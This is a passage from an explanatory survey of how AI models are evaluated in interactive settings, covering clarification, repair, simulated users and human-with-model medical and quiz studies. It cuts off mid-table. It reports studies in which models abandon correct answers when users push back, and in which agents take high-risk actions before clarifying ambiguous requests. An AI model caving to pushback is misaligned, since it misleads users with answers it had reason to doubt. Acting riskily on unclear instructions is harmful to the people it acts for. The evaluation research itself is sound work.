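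The transcripts suggested two reasons. Agents that had switched to conversation started breaking the strict format the services required, and they gave up after technical errors they might have worked around. Neither has much to do with understanding the user, so a tester who adds a way to ask questions should check that it hasn't disrupted the rest of the task.

### Noticing that something is missing

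A model might detect that a request lacks information without acting on it. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in *Knowing When Not to Answer* by probing models' internal activity. They built 423 sharded conversations, with one requirement per turn, and labelled each turn by whether the model had enough information yet. Given one turn with enough information and one without, the probes ranked the pair correctly about 93% of the time in four open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, compared with 50% for guessing.

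Part of this success may come from tracking the length of the conversation, since later turns are more likely to have enough information. Among turns with the same number, the figure fell to about 80%, and a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages did equally well. The network's activity contains the information, but this doesn't show that the model detects the gap or that the information affects whether it answers. Probes trained on single questions also transferred poorly to conversations, usually indicating one or two turns too early that the model had enough information.

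Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pardon?*, tested whether models ask for a repeat when a recording lacks the words needed to answer a spoken question. They took 1,000 recordings from each of two datasets and replaced the words that contained the answer with silence or noise, so that even a person could not have answered. In a control version, they masked an unimportant word such as "the". Without this control, a model could get a perfect repair score by asking for a repeat whenever a word was masked.

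Gemini 2.5 answered 99.5% of the answerable items in the first dataset correctly, but its repair score on the unanswerable ones was 63 out of 100. A request for the missing information earned full credit, and "I don't know" earned half. On the second dataset, which had longer recordings, it answered 65.7% of the answerable items correctly and had a repair score of 11.2. Qwen2.5-Omni had an accuracy of 77.3% and a repair score of 1.0 on the first dataset. High accuracy did not guarantee good repair, at least in these models, which are no longer current.

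A wrong guess in this test could come from a model that missed the gap or from one that noticed it and guessed anyway. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, helps to separate the two by sorting responses into those that ask a question, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of recognising the gap. A stated assumption is good evidence that the model noticed the gap. It can also be a better repair than a question, because the user gets a full answer and can see at once whether the assumption was wrong.

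### Choosing to ask

In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two open-weight models ambiguous requests without warning them about the ambiguity, and the models usually tried to answer in the first turn. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.4 made an average of 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation. Instructing it to ask about any ambiguity cut this to 0.28, but the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2, and GPT-5.4 now asked 1.83 questions per conversation that it had already asked or that the user had already settled.

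The model's final accuracy changed little, from 63.5% to 59.8%, probably because the simulated user corrected every wrong assumption, so the model could learn the same facts by guessing as by asking. This kind of test measures how much effort the user must make, which matters to users, but it can't show what would happen if a user failed to spot a mistake.

Mistakes are also harder to undo when an agent can act. In about 70% of DRIFT-Bench cases where a request rested on a false assumption or lacked an important value, agents took a high-risk action before clarifying the request.

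The scaffold, the software around a model, affects how often the model asks clarifying questions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four scaffolds on 48 tasks. Averaged over the models and the incomplete versions of the tasks, agents asked a question in 26.6% of runs with one scaffold and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. A tester who used only one scaffold could easily attribute its effect to the model.

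The agents seldom asked about rules. When the researchers left out a restriction, such as a ban on using certain information, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions. But they broke the unstated rule in every completed run, so their success rate was 0%. It would be a mistake to read that score as total inability, because nobody had told the agents the rule and the test did not reply to agents that asked.

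To estimate how much replies would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average on the full instructions. By this estimate, replies would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when a rule was missing. These figures are probably optimistic, because they assume that the reply to any question would have supplied all the missing information.

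An evaluation that counts only how often a model asks about incomplete instructions would give a perfect score to a model that asks about everything. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to clarify, therefore reports two figures. The trained agent asked about 85.6% of the incomplete instructions, and it decided correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, including complete ones. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially on the second measure. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) compares a neutral prompt with one that warns of possible ambiguity. If a model asks good questions only after the warning, it is able to ask them but can't be relied on to do so without a warning.

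### Asking a useful question

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 210 questions whose details fit both a well-known thing and an obscure one. One question describes a team sport in which players take turns to hit a fast projectile that the other side tries to intercept. The answer is hornussen, a Swiss game played with a plastic puck, but baseball also seems to fit. The agent can search the web, ask a simulated user a question or give its answer. The simulated user has a list of distinguishing details and can reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

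GPT-5 answered 13.7% of the questions correctly when it could search and ask for clarification, and 67.9% when it was given all the distinguishing details. It had up to 20 rounds per task and was told in the prompt that most of the questions had hidden complexities, but it asked fewer than two clarifying questions per task on average. Deng and colleagues attributed about 70% of its failures to answering too soon.

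The researchers then made models ask a minimum number of questions on a sample of 50 tasks. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 20%, its best result when it could choose how many to ask, to 40% when it had to ask at least eight. The researchers conclude that models have a latent capability that they fail to use. That seems reasonable for GPT-5, but GPT-4o-mini never got above 6%, although it asked between 11 and 17 questions per task, and Claude Sonnet 4 never got above 18%. In a separate analysis, 38.1% of GPT-5's questions were useful, compared with 21.5% of GPT-4o-mini's. One agent given the hornussen question asked four questions, all based on the idea that the sport resembled hockey, and answered "Ice Hockey".

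In FinInteract, GPT-5 scored 20.2% when it could choose whether to ask questions, but 1.5% when it had to ask four times. It scored 95.4% when it received the user's exact specification. The 1.5% is close to the 0.6% it scored from memory alone, so the requirement to ask may have disrupted the rest of its work. A low score with forced questions therefore doesn't prove that a model has nothing useful to ask. The score with full information is a better guide to whether it can do the task.

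Newer models have the same difficulty. FinInteract tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. None scored above 44% when allowed to ask clarifying questions, and 11 did no better than when they could only search.

### Using the reply

Wang and colleagues argue that these models ask the right question and then fail to turn the reply into the right answer. They base this on the finding that over 80% of questions concerned the right kind of ambiguity, such as which part of the company the user meant. But in FinInteract, too, the simulated user gives only yes-or-no replies, which often leave several readings open. The average ambiguity was 2.2 bits, or between four and five equally likely readings, and one yes-or-no reply provides at most one bit. A model that asks "Do you mean the whole company?" and gets the reply "no" has asked about the right thing but may still have to guess.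 Showing that models misuse replies would require examining conversations in which the replies had ruled out every reading but one.

Kamiński and colleagues built conversations that provide more direct evidence. When the model asks a question, the user replies with the exact requirement it asked about, and the remaining requirements still arrive later. In one condition, the software made the model ask exactly when it lacked information it needed, so the model didn't have to notice the gap or choose to ask. In another, the software made it ask on randomly chosen turns. The table gives the percentage of conversations that succeeded.

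| Model | No added instructions | Questions at random turns | Questions exactly when needed | User's messages restated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76.4 | 51.0 | 72.1 | 83.7 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 59.8 | 53.7 | 68.1 | 82.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 50.6 | 30.0 | 66.0 | 63.1 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 81.1 | 58.4 | 86.1 | 85.6 |

Perfectly timed questions helped three of the models and slightly hurt Qwen. When all the user's messages were restated together (last column), Qwen and Granite scored 12 and 14 points higher than with perfectly timed questions, which suggests that they had trouble using the replies on tasks they could otherwise do. Gemma and Ministral did no better with the restatement, so their remaining failures may come from the tasks themselves.

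### Finding the turn that went wrong

A user who rejects an answer doesn't always explain what was wrong with it. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes an assistant that hears "Not before 6 p.m." and records that the user wants a flight before 6 p.m. The user will reject every flight it proposes, and the rejections alone won't reveal the error.

Their method, called Loci, estimates which of the assistant's recorded interpretations is to blame. Let $b(x)$ be the probability, after a rejection, that the user wants option $x$. Let $\ell_i(x)$ be 1 if interpretation $i$ allows that option and 0 if it excludes it. The probability that interpretation $i$ is wrong is then

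$$c_i = \sum_x b(x)\,[1-\ell_i(x)].$$

In a simple case, this can be done by counting. Suppose the assistant has recorded a departure time, a price limit and a wish for a direct flight. It is certain that exactly one of these is wrong, and there is no other reason to suspect one more than another. Apart from the rejected flight, six flights conflict only with the recorded time, two only with the price limit and two only with the wish for a direct flight, so the probability that the time is wrong is 6 in 10. Loci drops an interpretation if it is very likely to be wrong, checks it with the user if the evidence is less clear, and otherwise keeps it.

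Morosini and colleagues tested this in guessing games where a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, asked its own questions and made its own mistakes. After a wrong guess, Loci needed an average of 8.1 further exchanges to reach the right answer, compared with 41.8 when the assistant started over. Llama also ranked its own interpretations by how likely they were to need repair. Using Loci's ranking instead, and checking the interpretations in the same way, reduced the exchanges needed to recover by 41%. Llama was a poor judge of its own mistakes, perhaps because the misunderstanding that caused them also affected its diagnosis.

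A model that keeps failing after being told "that's wrong" may be able to do the task but unable to find its error. A tester can test this by pointing out the misinterpretation and letting the model continue, taking care not to give away the answer.

### Hints and extra attempts

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans succeeded only when he could see someone who knew the answer. When the taps reached the right number, questioners unknowingly made a slight movement, and Hans stopped tapping.

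A simulated user who knows the answer can help a model in a similar way. In DRIFT-Bench, the simulated user saw the original instructions and could guide the agent towards the true goal, so some of the recovery may have come from hints the agent hadn't asked for.

Scripted replies reduce this risk. In the study by Kamiński and colleagues, a language model only chose which requirement a question was about, and the software sent that requirement word for word. A person who checked 60 exchanges judged 56 of the replies correct and found none that revealed too much. The simulated user built by Dutta and colleagues just told the model to use its best judgement when a question was unrelated to the ambiguity.

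Restricting a simulated user's replies can withhold help that a real user would give. When Deng and colleagues let their simulated user reply in ordinary sentences instead of only yes or no, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 13.7% to 25.7%. It reached 67.9% with full information, so the yes-or-no format explains only part of the gap.

A correction also reveals that the model's answer was wrong, which can raise a score without giving any hint about the task. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt, and the user says "Try again" only after a wrong answer. As with pass@k, its chance of success rises to $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 75\%$ within two attempts and 87.5% within three. On a yes-or-no question, a model that can only guess could reach 100% within two attempts by switching its answer after "Try again". But if the user says "Try again" after right and wrong answers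 alike, and only the last answer counts, the model with a 50% chance on each independent attempt stays at 50%.

Extra attempts can raise a model's success rate considerably, even without corrections. On the incomplete tasks in Huang and colleagues' AM-Bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 24.8% of single runs, but it succeeded at least once in three runs 39.9% of the time, with no user input. If a study allowed three attempts with corrections and only one without them, about 15 percentage points of the apparent benefit of repair could come from the extra attempts.

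A fair comparison allows the same number of attempts in every condition and scores them by the same rule. LHAW did this by allowing three attempts both with and without the tool for asking clarifying questions. A further condition can replace the correction with a neutral message, such as "Please look at your answer again", which serves as a placebo. If the neutral message helps as much as the correction, the content of the correction probably wasn't what helped.

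The placebo may also do harm, as neutral questions did in Intent-Eval. The randomly timed questions in the table above, which served as a control for timing, lowered success by 6 to 25 points. If a correction is compared only with no extra turn, the harm from the interruption can hide the benefit of what the user said.

### Giving up a correct answer

Some models drop a correct answer when a user questions it. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right before a challenge, $k$ the share of right answers that the model keeps, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Its accuracy after the challenge is

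$$p' = pk + (1-p)f.$$

A model that starts at 80% accuracy, keeps 85% of its right answers and fixes 40% of its wrong ones ends up at 76%. It corrects mistakes fairly well, but its accuracy still falls because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

*Are You Sure?*, a 2023 study by Philippe Laban and three other researchers, challenged ten models' answers to classification questions without giving new information. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 17%. *SycEval*, a 2025 study by Aaron Fanous and colleagues, found that versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave way to a user's rebuttal in about 58% of all cases and moved to a wrong answer in about 15% of all cases. These results are a good reason to test current models, but they don't reliably estimate how often those models give way, because developers have since replaced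 the ones studied.

Many tests of repair can't detect this problem because the simulated user objects only to wrong answers, so a model that changes its answer at any objection looks good at accepting corrections. To fix this, testers can challenge some right answers too, and report $k$ and $f$ separately. This is similar to Moore and Frye's addition to the teddy bear experiment.

When a model abandons a correct answer after a challenge, evaluators can better judge whether it was capable of the task if they know how consistently it gave that answer beforehand. A model that is right in half of its runs may have been guessing, and has some reason to reconsider when a user objects. If it gives the same right answer in ten out of ten separate runs but drops it when someone asks "Are you sure?", it could evidently do the task, and the challenge caused the failure.

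## Simulated users as a source of error

In most of these tests, a language model also plays the user. The silent user in sharded conversations can distort a score even when it follows its instructions, and many simulated users don't follow theirs. Scoring only the outcome doesn't show whether the simulated user or the tested model caused a failure.

### How a simulated customer works

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes the full instructions for its simulated customer. The benchmark adds telephone support to the airline and retail customer-service tasks of τ-Bench. GPT-4.1 plays the customer and receives a scenario that the agent never sees. In one scenario, Sophia Silva wants to book the same flight she took on 10 May, for herself and Kevin Smith. She knows her user ID but not the flight number. She will pay up to $500, and if the price is higher she will travel alone.

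In every scenario, the customer must not invent facts, should wait for the agent to ask before giving information, and must continue until it has achieved its goal. It ends the conversation by writing one of three special markers, which mean that it has what it wanted, that the agent has transferred it to someone else, or that the scenario doesn't cover what has happened.

*τ-Knowledge* gives the model that plays the user if-then rules for the points that matter most and lets it improvise the rest. For example, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the simulated customer mentions that one has turned up in a jacket pocket.

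### Ending too soon and saying too much

In one retail conversation from τ²-bench, the agent asked the simulated customer to confirm a change to an order. The customer confirmed it, thanked the agent and included the marker that ends the conversation in the same message. The conversation stopped before the agent could make the change, so the agent failed the task. Its score was the same as if it had forgotten to change the order.

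A simulator can also hide a real weakness by helping too much. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) quotes a simulated telecom customer who opens with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." The agent needs those details to find the account, and the test was supposed to make it ask for them. An agent that never asks callers who they are could pass with this customer but get stuck with one who waits to be asked.

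Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and had seven models play the user. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which model played the user, a gap much too large to be chance. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulator had broken at least one of its instructions.

The simulated users' most common fault was giving information too early. When they did, the success rate of the agent, GPT-5.5, was only 4.3 percentage points lower on average, and by the median difference it was 3.3 points higher. But in successful conversations with these users, the agent made about one fewer tool call. It would probably have asked for the details anyway, so it gained little from getting them early. A weaker agent might gain more, but the study tested only one agent.

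Simulators that strayed from their goal were rarer but far more damaging. The agent's success rate was about 52 percentage points lower in those conversations, although difficult tasks may have confused both the simulator and the agent. These figures rely on a language model's judgments of the simulators, and only one researcher checked a sample of those judgments.

The choice of simulator sometimes matters less. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of agents that use apps on a person's behalf, changing the model that played the user hardly affected GPT-5.5's scores, which had a standard deviation of 2.2 points on one measure and 1.4 on another.

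### Audits of simulator errors

For τ²-bench, two annotators read each of 200 conversations and looked for mistakes by the simulated customer. They counted a mistake as critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task.

| Domain | Conversations | With any simulator error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

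The published table's caption says telecom had no critical errors, but the table lists three, and the paper's text also gives a figure of 6%.

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the customer's tools. The simulated customer has a simulated phone, with functions such as reading the status bar and turning off airplane mode. When the agent asks whether there is a signal, the simulator can call a function and report the result instead of making something up. Invented or misstated details accounted for 15 of the 47 airline errors and none of the eight telecom errors. In all eight, the customer ended the conversation as though the agent had transferred it, before the agent had done so.

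The explanation is plausible, but telecom tasks also differ from the others in ways unrelated to tools, and Barres and colleagues have not tried adding tools to the airline and retail domains. Critical errors occurred in six retail conversations and three telecom conversations, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference in all errors, 20 against eight, is less likely to be chance.

Tools also don't stop a simulated customer from volunteering information. In Jain and Sandhu's study, 39.7% of all telecom conversations succeeded even though the simulator had broken an instruction. One simulated customer wrote that it was turning off airplane mode but never called the function, so the phone stayed in that mode. With tools, a program can detect this kind of mistake. A check of the tool records found that the simulator had skipped a required action in 54 of 658 telecom conversations.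 The language-model judge had found nothing wrong with the simulator in 23 of those 54.

The simulator in τ-Knowledge made 4 critical errors in 194 conversations, or about 2%. Its newer model, GPT-5.2, and the if-then rules may have kept the rate low, but that rate doesn't carry over to other tests. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) reports that an ordinary simulator failed to complete 137 of 500 workflows, compared with 34 for an improved one. The assistant chose the right tool 99.98% of the time, so blaming it for the 137 failures would have been almost entirely wrong. In half of its errors, the ordinary simulator skipped steps, did them in the wrong order or switched to a fallback plan too early.

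The wording of the simulator's instructions may also affect how often the simulator causes failures. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the τ-Bench tasks, had more failures attributable to the simulator than another Japanese version with different simulator instructions.

### Simulators compared with people

Even a simulator that follows its instructions perfectly may not behave like a person. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on τ-Bench's 115 retail tasks. The agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

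They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. To cover a range of difficulty, they chose three tasks that the agent had never completed in five simulated runs, three that it had completed once, and so on up to five. The agent's success rate with simulated users was therefore 50%, compared with 45.2% with American participants.

This small difference conceals larger ones that partly cancel out. Let $s_i$ be the success rate at difficulty level $i$, and let $w_i$ be the share of the human conversations at that level. The calibration error is the average size of the gap:

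$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_i w_i\,\bigl|\,s_i^{\text{people}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}}\,\bigr|.$$

For the American participants it was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of five simulated runs. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulators make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones look too easy.

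Task selection explains some of this. An agent with a 30% chance of completing a task will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, so the agent probably failed some of the "impossible" tasks through bad luck. Those tasks would have looked easier in a second set of simulated runs too. Bad luck can't explain the shortfall on the moderate tasks in the same way, because their simulated success rate was already slightly below the benchmark's average. But there were only three tasks at each level.

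The match also varied between groups of people. These figures are for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Participants | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Across all ages, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. The 50% rate with simulated users was about right for the first group and roughly 11 points too high for the second. The gap remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. However, all the standard dialect speakers were white and all the others were Black, so the study can't separate dialect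 from other differences between the groups. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

The researchers also examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones, and the user alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones. This suggests that simulators underrepresent problems that begin with the user. But the human participants were acting from a script, and one who forgets a scripted wish causes a failure, whereas a real customer is much less likely to forget what they came for. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), which used a later version of the benchmark, attributes only 21% of failed conversations with people to the user, so the true share is still very uncertain.

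Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

People and GPT-4o wrote very differently when playing customers. When the agent asked one participant for a name and postcode, the participant replied only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and added that it couldn't remember its order number. The participant took eight turns to finish the task, and GPT-4o took three. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Polite phrases appeared in 49% of GPT-4o's messages and 15% of people's.

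Zhou and colleagues argue that cooperative simulators put agents in an "easy mode". That fits the higher scores, but they didn't vary the simulators' behaviours one at a time, so it isn't clear which ones raise the score. In Jain and Sandhu's study, whether the simulator volunteered information made little difference to GPT-5.5. Perhaps the simulator's patience with the agent's mistakes matters more.

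A simulator can also produce the right score without behaving much like a person. Zhou and colleagues found a calibration error of 8.1 points both when they compared groups of people with one another and when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the simulator. But on their overall measure of resemblance to people, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 out of 100, compared with 92.7 for people.

Asking a simulator to act more like a person does not reliably fix the problem. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back after errors, its calibration error on 50 tasks rose from 18 to 29 points. When Seshadri and colleagues told their simulator to be less polite, it matched Indian and Kenyan participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English better, but Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English worse.

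### Difficult users and models trained to imitate people

Some researchers make simulated users difficult on purpose. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) describes users who ask for unavailable services, go off topic, become impatient or send incomplete messages. These users still provide everything the agent needs to complete the task, so the failures are more informative than those caused by missing information. Leading agents performed significantly worse with them. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, a 2025 study by Muyu He and colleagues, also found that agents succeeded less often when users were impatient, incoherent or sceptical.

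These tests can show that an agent copes badly with a particular kind of user behaviour. Estimating the effect on its overall success would also require knowing how often real users behave that way. A more demanding character doesn't always lower the score. In τ²-bench, agents did worse with an anxious phone user than with a fairly confident one, but no worse than with a user who had no assigned personality.

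Another approach is to train a model on real users' messages. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) introduced UserLM-8B, which resembled real users more closely than assistants prompted to play them. On coding and math tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% with an ordinary simulator and 57.4% with UserLM-8B. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, takes results like this as evidence of weaknesses that cooperative simulators had hidden.

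A simulator that plays the user badly could also lower an agent's score. Zhou and colleagues found that UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The agent scored lower with all four of the specialised models they tested than with people, which they attribute to the models' trouble following complicated instructions.

*CUEing User Simulators* offers good evidence for their explanation. An agent succeeded in 22% of conversations with the UserLM simulator and 61% of those with people, but the simulator caused 75% of the failures in the UserLM conversations. Without the failures caused by the user or the test environment, the success rates were 70% with UserLM and 75% with people. This correction doesn't work for a simulator that is too helpful, because it removes failures but not undeserved successes. With an ordinary GPT-5.4 Mini simulator, the corrected rate was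 81%, still six points higher than with people.

Realism and reliability may need separate tests. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small models on tens of thousands of real technical-support chats. Volunteers at their company found conversations from one model, with only half a billion parameters, almost as realistic as real ones. They found GPT-4o-mini's conversations the least realistic. But as a judge, GPT-4o-mini gave its own simulated customers 4.98 for coherence and real customers 4.52. A high score from a language model is therefore weak evidence that a simulated user resembles a real one. The researchers did not use their simulators to score agents, so it is unclear whether the realistic model could carry out a complicated scenario.

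### Rankings survive better than success rates

Simulated users are much cheaper than human participants and easier to control. The simulated customer in τ²-bench cost about six cents per conversation. Participants in *Lost in Simulation* needed around 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, so at $15 an hour each conversation would cost more than $2. A tester can also run the same simulated scenario hundreds of times and decide which fact the user reveals and when. People can't repeat a conversation as consistently, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of one missing fact.

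A simulator that makes every agent look 10 points better gives the wrong success rates but the right ranking. Several studies suggest that simulators rank models fairly accurately. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 human conversations about math tutoring and document writing. Simulators that had profiles of the users reached a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human judgements, where 1 is a perfect match. In *EIBench* (2026), which tests how well models help people manage their emotions, two simulators' rankings correlated at 0.93 with each other, and at 0.82 and 0.70 with a ranking by people.

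However, each simulator in EIBench gave a higher score to its own model, and the 0.93 excludes those models. A few other models moved several places when people did the ranking. But favouritism need not ruin a whole ranking. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that when simulators deliberately favoured an agent, Kendall's tau, a measure of ranking agreement, fell by only 0.04. This means about another 2% of agent pairs were in the wrong order, which would still matter to a buyer choosing between the two agents in one of those pairs.

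A high rank correlation can also come from differences that are easy to predict. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared older open-weight models with people who had seen the start of an AI answer and had to decide whether to rely on it. The 15 conditions combined five subjects with three levels of confidence in the wording. Qwen2.5 72B's ranking of the conditions had a correlation of 0.87 with the human ranking, although its reliance rates were wrong by 30.9 points on average. But most of the variation came from people relying more on confident answers, and a rule based only on the confidence level reached 0.94. For differences between subjects, Qwen's average error was 19.6 points, while assuming no difference would have given an error of 4.6.

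Simulated users are more reliable for finding the direction of a large effect than for measuring its size. *HAS-Bench* (2026) compared agents working alone with agents that could get help from a simulated person. Help improved results with every simulator tested, but by different amounts. Agreement between simulators could still reflect a fault they share, such as excessive politeness. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold.

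## People using a model compared with the model alone

Some researchers give the same tasks to a model alone, to people alone and to people using the model, rather than simulating users. The difference between the model's score alone and the score of people using it shows how much better or worse performance is when a person uses the model, provided that both scores measure the same thing.

### Ten medical scenarios

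*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action. In one, a student at the cinema gets a sudden, very severe headache caused by bleeding around the brain. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key.

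Participants each worked through up to two scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the web before answering. A control group used whatever they normally used at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 responses.

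The researchers also gave the full scenarios and the same questions directly to the models, 60 times per scenario. The table gives the results in percentages.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |

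Participants using these models did much worse than the models alone, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the participants using a model named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

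### From the model's suggestion to the user's answer

The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when tested alone and 69% of the time in conversation, so part of the loss came before the model had made a useful suggestion. The rest came afterwards, because participants went on to name a relevant condition in at most about half of the conversations where the model had named one.

To find out what happened in the first stage, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. In one conversation about gallstones, the participant never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A doctor would have asked about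 these details, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. Two others focused on a minor phrase in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One recommended calling a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

Two participants given the headache scenario described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the participant told to seek emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important sign of bleeding around the brain. The omission may explain why the model missed the bleeding in the other case. The advice was still wrong, since the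 remaining symptoms also fit meningitis, another emergency.

In the second stage, participants had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were in the answer key. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were in the key. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants chose only slightly better than chance.

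### Why 95% and 34% are hard to compare

Both scores come from the same question, but the scoring favors long lists because a response counted as correct if any listed condition matched the key, with no penalty for wrong ones. If each condition independently has a 40% chance of matching, a list of five passes $1-0.6^5 \approx 92\%$ of the time. Participants usually gave one condition. If the models gave four or five when tested alone, much of the gap could come from the length of the lists.

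When tested alone, the models also received the scenario as the doctors had written it, whereas participants had to decide which parts to pass on. The researchers had deliberately included irrelevant details about diet, work and family history. This resembles being a patient in some ways, but someone with a real headache doesn't have to look up whether it started suddenly, so participants may have left out some details because they were working from a written description.

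The question about the course of action gives a cleaner comparison because everyone had to choose one of five options. The models alone averaged 56.3%, about 12 points above the best group of participants, though for Llama 3 the gap between the model and its users could be due to chance. The loss in conversation therefore looks real but much smaller than the headline figures suggest. Participants who used a model can be compared directly with the control group, since both were people answering the same questions under the same rule, and that comparison gives no sign that having a model helped.

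Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these results well. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either in all ten runs or in none, while people's choices varied much more.

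The study took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models tested alone would probably score higher on choosing a course of action. But these three already named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so better medical knowledge could hardly have helped with identifying conditions. Any improvement there would have to come from asking patients better questions and making clear which suggestion to take seriously.

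### ChatBench

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made a similar comparison with questions that have a single right answer. It used 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU in mathematics, physics and moral judgement. Participants answered three questions alone and then nine with an unnamed chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. They earned ten cents for each correct answer. The full dataset, including pilot studies, contains 7,336 conversations.

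The researchers also tested each model alone, 50 times per question, in two ways. In one, the model had to reply with a single letter. In the other, it received only the question and the options, and GPT-4o extracted the answer from its free-text reply. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The joint scores are for participants who could use the chatbot straight away.

| Model and subject | Model alone, letter | Model alone, free text | People alone | People using the model |
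|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | | | | |
| Elementary maths | 74 | 99 | 78 | 92 |
| High-school maths | 49 | 85 | 41 | 70 |
| College maths | 44 | 73 | 28 | 52 |
| Physics | 96 | 97 | 55 | 84 |
| Moral scenarios | 80 | 72 | 73 | 79 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | |
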